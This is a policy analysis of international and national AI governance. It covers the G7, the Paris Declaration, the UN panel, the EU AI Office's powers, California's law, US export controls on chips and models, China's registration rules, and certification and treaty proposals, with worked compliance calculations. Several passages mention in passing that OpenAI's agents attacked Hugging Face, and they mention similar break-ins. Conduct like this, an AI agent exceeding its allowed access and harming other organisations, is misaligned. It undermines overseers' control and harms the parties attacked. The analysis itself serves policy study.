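The call still has some value because the signatories together buy a lot of AI, and the European Union can set conditions for selling models in its market. But the leaders didn't threaten to use that power, and an institution made up only of these countries would need permission from Washington and Beijing to see almost anything of interest.

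The UK's absence is a little surprising, since its own guardrails overlap heavily with the first two requests. Burnham had said that same week that he would use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Signing a call for a new institution would have made it harder for Britain to play that role with the Americans.

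### The G7 and Paris

The G7 is smaller than the G20 and has fewer disagreements to settle. When its leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026, the G7 took up a plan for "trusted partners" on AI. Governments will share more with a few allies than with the whole G20, especially about model weaknesses that an attacker could use. However, a group of trusted partners almost certainly excludes China, and allies tend to be reluctant to accuse one another in public.

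That November, French President Emmanuel Macron convened a wider group of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, at the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. Of the G7 countries, Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked force.

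Parts of the full text from the Government of the Netherlands support this. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue what it already does. The signatories also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" for incidents. The signatories included OpenAI and Hugging Face, and they wrote this about four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

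The signatories also made two better promises, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to put them in a shared public repository. If they keep these promises, outsiders could compare named models, which they can't do with the anonymous results of the institutes' latest joint exercise. How much gets published will depend largely on who decides which findings are sensitive.

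The governments also committed to offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. This may be the most practical commitment in the declaration. An employee can reveal an unreported incident or a secret model without the company's consent, which is the kind of evidence verification needs. Each government can set up such a channel without agreement from Washington or Beijing, although a law in Norway may not give much protection to an employee in California.

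### The UN's panel and Dialogue

Of the three, the UN has the most members and the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, whose mandate excludes military AI, consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

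The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss AI policy, including the panel's report. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

Neither body can demand documents from a developer, test an unreleased model or find that a country has broken a rule. The panel could still help an overseer by giving governments a common account of the risks, much as the UN's climate panel has done for climate talks. But its yearly report may be too slow, because the way a leading company does its research can change within six months.

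The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have prevented the panel from starting work. However, majority voting can't make American developers talk to the panel.

Only the UN Security Council could go further, because it can impose duties on every country, as it did in 2004 with its resolution on weapons of mass destruction. It met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. The United States and China each have a veto, so a binding resolution would need at least their tacit consent.

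| Test | Manchester Compact, as proposed | Paris Declaration | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None yet | Promises with no legal force | None on developers |
| Access | Outside experts, on terms nobody has set | Outside evaluators, where "appropriate" | No right to see unreleased models |
| Independence | Undecided, and G20 texts need consensus | No common body to make findings | Experts serve personally but can't rule on compliance |
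| Sanction | None yet | None | None |
| Durability | The G20 chair changes every year | No permanent body to follow up | Needs no ratification; the Assembly can change it |

### Britain between Washington and Beijing

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in December that Britain needs both the United States and China. Their companies build most frontier models, and if either country stays out, the other has an excuse to do the same. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, getting both to take part will be hard because Burnham has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, with a tight timetable and disagreements on his own side.

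That article's headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", the obvious alternative if the G20 can't agree. European governments got around Russia's veto on export controls in a similar way, but a coalition without the United States and China would make few of the products it wanted to control. Its members would have to rely for leverage on their markets, or on whatever developers value in AISI's testing.

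If Britain keeps every member in the negotiations, any of them can hold out for weaker wording. The United States could probably accept a promise that each country will check its own developers, and China could probably accept a statement about human control that goes through the UN. A text that satisfied both might include very little about who can inspect a lab. Britain could reduce the damage by asking for a few narrow measures that neither power has much reason to refuse, such as a common definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting one. Officials could agree on those well before the leaders meet.

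Even a strong compact would not reach G20 leaders until the end of Britain's presidency. South Korea is due to take over for 2028, and it would then have to check whether members had kept their commitments.

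## National and regional law as the source of binding force

A government can turn an informal AI standard into a legal duty if it has power over the developer, its customers or its chips. By late 2026 the EU had the most complete law of this kind. It could test models and take them off the market, but had so far mostly asked companies questions. The United States had forced a leading developer to withdraw two models, but had not published a standard for when it might do so again. Chinese law requires developers to register public AI services, largely so that the state can control what people read. None of these governments has reliable information about models that companies use only internally.

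### The EU's law and its voluntary code

Bank standards became binding when national authorities wrote them into law. The EU's AI Act differs slightly in that it sets broad duties and lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they meet them.

Since August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, explain it to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The risks include cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to a European Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

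The Act doesn't specify what counts as an adequate test or a prompt report. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Where the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to show by other means that it meets them. That extra work is a good reason to sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused in July 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the first list of signatories contained no leading Chinese developer.

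The Act also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages such codes. The G20 or the network of testing institutes could therefore write a standard, and the EU could give it legal weight without passing a new law. The EU could also leave out any part it disliked, as it did with the Basel Committee's CVA charge.

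### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Before August 2026, the EU needed developers' consent to access their models. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI granted the EU access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

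Those powers took effect on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require fixes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code. It can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

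The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

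In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but the Commission would not discuss which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

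That was four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents already existed, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it, and lawyers could argue about whether the Act covered a model still in testing.

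It is too early to blame the AI Office for not having fined anyone, since big EU cases often take years. Under its draft procedures, the office would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A fine after ten years would do little about a dangerous model, so the power to quickly restrict such a model matters more.

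Uuk summarizes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups make a more serious criticism. The strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check their claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal right to check these claims but now needs enough skilled people to do it.

### California's law

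California has the nearest American equivalent. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies had only promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024. California has therefore turned part of an informal pledge into a legal duty, although each company still sets its own risk thresholds.

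Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the law's definition concerns incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Bad publicity would probably hurt more, and the law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may be more useful than its fines.

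### What Washington did without a new law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly created no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, a mandatory scheme would have needed a new statute or authority under an existing one, and the order invoked neither.

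The Commerce Department already had such authority over exports. American export law covers technology as well as goods, and giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. On 12 June the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. An online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, so a ban on foreigners can make a model unavailable to everyone. Both models were available again on 1 July.

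Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. So within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing, the government had decided who could use the newest models from two leading developers.

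This was faster and tougher than anything the EU has done, but outsiders do not know what the rules are. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August and did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). It is unclear which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

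Without published criteria, a safety decision is hard to tell from a political one. One critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously alarmed the government and suspected that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way. I doubt that outsiders can determine the government's motive, which is a good reason to want written rules.

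The White House accord of 29 September is public but voluntary. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as designed, and to keep those systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the agreement to a constitution. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

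In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that hires its auditor can presumably also replace it.

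The accord may still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an audit it never had would risk a lawsuit, but openly leaving the accord would not carry that risk.

### Chips as a lever

The United States also has power over developers abroad, because American companies design most of the chips those developers want. It had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet from a data center in a country such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026).

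An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so:

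12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At ordinary efficiency, 760 H100s would need more than two years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from renting a frontier-scale cluster without a license. Smaller jobs, such as removing the safeguards from an existing model, could still fall below it. The rule adds together data centers linked into one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster across several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

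The rule concerns who the customer is, and doesn't require the customer to test its models or admit an inspector. It also gives Chinese developers more reason to buy Chinese chips, which would weaken the rule's leverage over time.

### What China requires

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data and keep prohibited content out of their answers, and since 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

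To prepare, the developer follows a technical standard that calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, from political content to discrimination. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard began as guidance, but companies had reason to follow it because regulators could refuse their registration. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration turned into a licensing regime and gave the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use.

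China has shown that a state can make developers test models before release. But the tests mostly concern what the models write, and the 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. If China's leaders wanted to, they could quite easily extend the existing process to those dangers. Foreign governments would then have to decide whether to trust test results that no independent body had checked.

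### What a later government could undo

| Measure | What it can compel | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, model tests, fixes, withdrawal, fines | The Parliament and member governments pass a new law |
| California's law | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The state repeals it, or Congress overrides it |
| June 2026 order | Nothing by itself | A president revokes it |
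| US export controls | A license, or an end to foreign access | The Commerce Department changes or stops enforcing the rules |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Companies or the White House drop it |
| China's 2023 rules | Registration, assessment and content controls | The agencies that issued them amend them |

American export rules have already changed with the presidency. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and rescinded most of it in a November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump also abolished a federal safety review and revived one 17 months later, PPC Land reported.

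A statute would last longer. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. They could try to write the accord's promises into law, but Trump could veto the bill.

EU law is harder to repeal, but lawmakers can delay it. They have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Yicai. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

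### Are a few jurisdictions enough?

The optimistic argument is that binding oversight needs only a few governments, not 190. Almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China, and most of the American ones want European customers. If those two countries and the EU adopted the same standard, it would cover nearly every frontier model. The Basel Committee, by comparison, has members from 28 jurisdictions.

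I think this is right about the number of jurisdictions but too optimistic about politics. With so few jurisdictions, each one is hard to replace. If a small country ignores the bank rules, the others can manage without it. If the United States declines to oversee its developers, the EU can bar them from its market but can't order a search of an office in San Francisco. A developer can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its new Llama models.

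Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem for the EU. The AI Act applies when a developer offers such a model in the EU, and the EU could fine the developer or restrict companies that host the model. But a recall can't retrieve copies already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips may delay the next model, but it doesn't affect models already released. Any safety test therefore has to come before publication, and the Chinese government is best placed to require it.

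Most of these laws do not cover models that companies use only internally. The AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the safety duties for systemic-risk models are meant to apply throughout their development. If a developer never offers a model in Europe, the AI Office has little basis for asking to see it. California does more, requiring its largest developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write these themselves. After the summer's break-ins, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

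A host government can also prevent another jurisdiction from examining a model. When the Commission sought access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, Anthropic said it needed Washington's permission, and Washington generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to people cited in PPC Land's account. The EU now has a legal right to evaluate models on its market. But if American law prohibited a developer from providing the access this requires, the developer could avoid the conflict by withdrawing from the EU. European customers would lose the model, and the Commission still wouldn't have tested it.

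## A certification scheme for frontier AI, worked through

The most developed plan for joining national AI laws into one system is jurisdictional certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each member would hold its own developers to a common minimum standard, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with any country that didn't meet it. Governments could set this up without a treaty. The scheme would probably work on mid-sized countries that depend on foreign chips and customers, but much less well on the United States and China, where almost all the leading developers are.

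### From standard to appeal

The plan borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States, and China and the European Union have related rules. Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of that, but the risk of losing access to the US market also gives governments a reason to oversee their airlines well.

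An AI scheme would start with a standard. In the 2023 version, each country would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The suggested threshold for models was 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's. The network of testing institutes could draft such a standard, but most countries would have to change their laws to meet it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description of the models they regulate or the content those models produce.

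Auditors would then review the country's laws and check whether its regulator has the staff and powers to enforce them, much as FATF assessors do. They would not normally examine the models, because governments with leading developers fear that foreign inspectors would learn their companies' secrets. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to inspect its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

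A country that passed would receive a certificate that it regulates its developers adequately. This is a weaker claim than that their models are safe, which nobody can yet certify. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Britain's AISI as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe.

Members would bar AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of these restrictions a condition of each member's own certificate. Normally, a government that punishes a violator gives up some of its own trade, so it is tempted to leave the job to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with the violator would risk exclusion too.

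Export restrictions are easier to enforce than an import ban, since customs officers can stop a crate of chips. An import ban has to cover software, and possibly any product made with uncertified AI. Timber poses a similar problem because legal and illegal logs look alike, so certifiers track wood from the forest to the shop. Software would need comparable records, and a seller could lie about which model wrote the code.

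A country that lost its certificate would want to appeal. A workable procedure might give it a month to answer the auditors and then send the dispute to three experts from uninvolved countries. The country could also complain to the World Trade Organization. Trade law lets governments restrict imports to protect life or essential security, but a panel may ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be allowed if they reduced the risks effectively. A complaint might not settle the dispute, though, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

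None of these steps needs a treaty, but several need national law.

| Step | Who could do it now | What new legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The network of testing institutes, with the OECD | None to write it; national laws to make developers follow it |
| Audit | OECD staff and experts from other countries | None if the country agrees; a national law to open developers' records |
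| Certificate | The body that runs the audits | None |
| Export restrictions | National export control agencies | Little, where licensing laws already cover chips |
| Import restrictions | Customs and market regulators | In most countries, a law that ties market access to the certificate |
| Appeal | A panel chosen by the members | None to give advice; national laws if its ruling is to lift a ban |

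### When a country would comply

A government that is tempted to cheat can compare what it would gain with what it might lose. It should comply if:

chance of detection × loss from exclusion > gain from defecting

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a company under Indian data protection law. In its illustrative example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and a company caught violating the law loses 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. The company should comply if the chance of both a breach and a penalty is above about 3%. With fines that large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

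Suppose Norland, an invented country with one frontier developer, could quietly waive the required safety tests. The developer would release its models sooner, earning the country an extra $10 billion in the year before the next audit. If Norland lost its certificate, it would lose $60 billion in sales and in access to chips. There is a 50% chance that auditors notice the violation and the organization publishes it. The expected loss is therefore $30 billion, three times the gain, so Norland complies. These figures are also invented, and a real country's odds would rarely be so lopsided.

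The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Case | Chance of detection | Loss | Gain | Expected loss | Does Norland comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | $60bn | $10bn | $30bn | Yes |
| The violation is internal | **10%** | $60bn | $10bn | $6bn | No |
| Norland is the largest market | 50% | **$12bn** | $10bn | $6bn | No |
| A rival bloc will trade | 50% | **$15bn** | $10bn | $7.5bn | No |
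| Norland is in a race | 50% | $60bn | **$50bn** | $30bn | No |

The chance of detection falls to 10% if Norland skips the tests only for a model that the developer uses internally, because the auditors would then see only what the regulator chose to write down. To deter Norland, the members would then have to threaten a loss of more than $100 billion.

Norland loses less from exclusion if it is the largest market and the main supplier of chips. Other members would hurt themselves by excluding it, so they would probably impose only a few token restrictions. Norland also loses less if a rival bloc buys most of what the members refuse. In either case, Norland would cheat even if the auditors worked just as well as before.

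In a race, Norland expects to gain more from the violation because it thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. The auditors would then need more than an 83% chance of detecting it. Dollars may also be the wrong measure, since a government that fears for its security might accept almost any loss of exports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing AI agreements by how much they would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. By that measure, the best rules are those that a country would gain little by breaking for a few months.

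The formula leaves out a lot, such as governments following rules out of habit or because their own voters want them. But it shows why a scheme with the same auditors and standard can work on one country and fail on another.

### How the scheme could fail

The most likely failure is that the United States or China never joins. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) says global coordination may have to wait for a crisis. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. Certification partly answers the Chinese objection, because foreign auditors would examine the regulator and not the weights.

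If the United States holds out, the best remedy is probably to start without it and make membership profitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards, so that developers compete on safety to sell there. American companies that wanted those customers might then lobby Washington to join. But a coalition without the United States would be threatening to cut off the country that supplies much of its AI. Even if the United States did join, Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could lead others to leave one after another.

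A member could also block an adverse finding. If the organization worked by strict consensus and Norland had a seat, the chance of detection in the formula would drop to zero. Adopting findings by default, as the WTO does with its rulings, would remove the veto, but powerful countries may not join a body they can't restrain. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade them to join, but it would also let them vote to protect one another.

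The assessors might also lack the expertise to judge what they were shown. Chatham House notes that Britain first gave its testing institute £100 million for two years, less than a major lab spends in a week. Britain has since provided much more money, but most countries have no comparable institute. Members could pool their experts in one team, which would pick random cases from the regulator's files and check them at the company. This would help a lot, but it would also bring back the foreign inspectors that the plan tries to avoid. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. A home regulator checking its national champion has much the same credibility problem.

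When governments began to share intelligence with the IAEA, it partly protected the material by limiting access to a few staff, making them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues expect similar precautions to help protect AI secrets but not to solve the problem.

Some countries would comply only on paper. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF as a success because the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But those ratings mostly describe laws, which the shell company experiment found that firms often ignored. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes this as a common failure of certification, in which the symbol has little substance behind it. Auditors could look for results by asking which license applications the regulator had refused and why, and by interviewing employees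 who had reported problems. However, a country might have only two or three frontier models, so a regulator that had never refused one could be lax or could be supervising careful developers.

Norland could turn to a rival forum instead. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, warn that overlapping institutions let dissatisfied countries choose the forum that suits them or set up alternatives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that is already visible. If China's organization in Shanghai issued a certificate that was easier to get, many countries would prefer it.

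The two blocs might still recognize each other's test results on a few narrow matters, such as whether a model can help someone build biological weapons. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that accredited third-party certification can give regulators with different rules enough confidence to rely on each other. But each bloc would accredit its own assessors and would be tempted to choose lenient ones, so whichever certificate is easier to get could set the standard for both.

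Finally, the procedure could be too slow to deter cheating. Suppose Norland gains $10 billion for each year it cheats, and the organization takes three years to investigate, hear the appeal and withdraw the certificate. Norland's total gain is then $30 billion, which equals its expected loss, so the threat no longer deters it. It would help if certificates expired after a year, or if the organization could provisionally suspend a certificate after a serious incident. But an organization that acts this fast will sometimes punish an innocent country, and its members would have to decide how many such mistakes they could tolerate.

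The standard would also go out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that was just over the threshold in August 2023 would cost about 2% as much to train by December 2026. If most of the saving came from better algorithms, a developer could match that model's performance while staying far below the threshold. Cihon and colleagues recommend building certificates around requirements that last, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical requirements as AI changes. However, the lasting requirements tend to reveal the least about a particular model.

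### The conditional AI safety treaty

The main rival proposal, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, starts with a treaty. It comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity's survival, and builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect only if AI systems show specified dangerous capabilities. Countries would sign the treaty now and agree to pause AI development if the danger became serious enough.

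Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which testing institutes would set a threshold of computing power and revise it over time. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors checked the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member countries would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military AI, which the certification plan leaves out, and it would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

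| Test | Certification | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | National law binds developers; countries choose whether to join | Countries must pause development that testers judge too risky |
| Access | Auditors see the regulator; the regulator sees the models | Public testers see inside models during development |
| Independence | Depends on the board's voting rules | Weak if each institute judges its own country's developers |
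| Sanction | Loss of trade in AI and chips | Left mostly to governments; a rival could end its own pause |
| Durability | Members can leave, and a large one might take others with it | Depends on the terms for withdrawal |

Some proposals are stricter than the conditional treaty, under which development could continue unless the testers objected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and pressure countries outside the agreement through chip controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions. Its restrictions might stay in place until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems.

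### Informal first or treaty first

The usual argument for starting informally is speed. Klein and Patrick call treaty negotiation a "painstaking process" and expect it to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They would begin with non-binding agreements that existing organizations gradually adopt. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, also notes a shift in American policy from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

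Supporters of a treaty can reply that governments sometimes negotiate quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, although it took effect only in 1947. Governments can also prepare a text before they are ready to sign it. Chatham House recommends such "off-the-shelf" agreements and points to the amendment that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft years before countries agreed to the amendment in 2016. Preparing a draft takes little effort and would not delay informal work, so the two sides have little reason to disagree about it. They do disagree about whether to wait for a crisis before pursuing a treaty. Waiting is a poor plan if the crisis could be an AI system that nobody can shut down.

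A treaty seems to have some advantage in legitimacy, because legislatures ratify treaties in public, while officials can agree on a certification standard with much less scrutiny. A small club that restricts its neighbors' trade will also look self-interested. Trager and colleagues accept that a club could lose legitimacy and compliance among the countries it leaves out, but they argue that trade restrictions are easier to defend at the WTO when they follow an international standard. A treaty that needs only Washington and Beijing would also leave out most of the world, and an agreement that includes everyone can have very little substance. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected little from February's AI summit in New Delhi because it had too many participants and agendas. It preferred developing solutions in smaller settings and using large meetings to spread them later.

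On reliability, each side has found a real weakness in the other's plan. Under certification, the trade penalty is weakest against the United States and China. The treaty's supporters can point to a different penalty: if one country breaks the pause, the other resumes its own development, without needing a board's permission. The skeptics answer that this works only if each country detects the other's violation in time, and that signing a treaty doesn't give anyone the means to do so.

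Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled this problem for a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The payoffs are illustrative. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without getting caught is worth 3.2, and getting caught, which restarts the race, is worth 1.0. The gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss from getting caught is 2.2, so the inequality used for Norland gives the chance of detection that the agreement needs:

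0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%

That sounds achievable, but inspectors have less time to catch a cheater as the pause goes on. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that began two years in would need less than six months. Inspectors would have to find it faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, that point would come after about 11 months. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, there is too little time for the agreement to work at all, which is discouraging if China is close to that position.

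The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving it keeps the agreement viable for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unviable from the first day. Testing institutes could start work on cheaper monitoring now, without a treaty, and a treaty signed before they succeeded might not last long.
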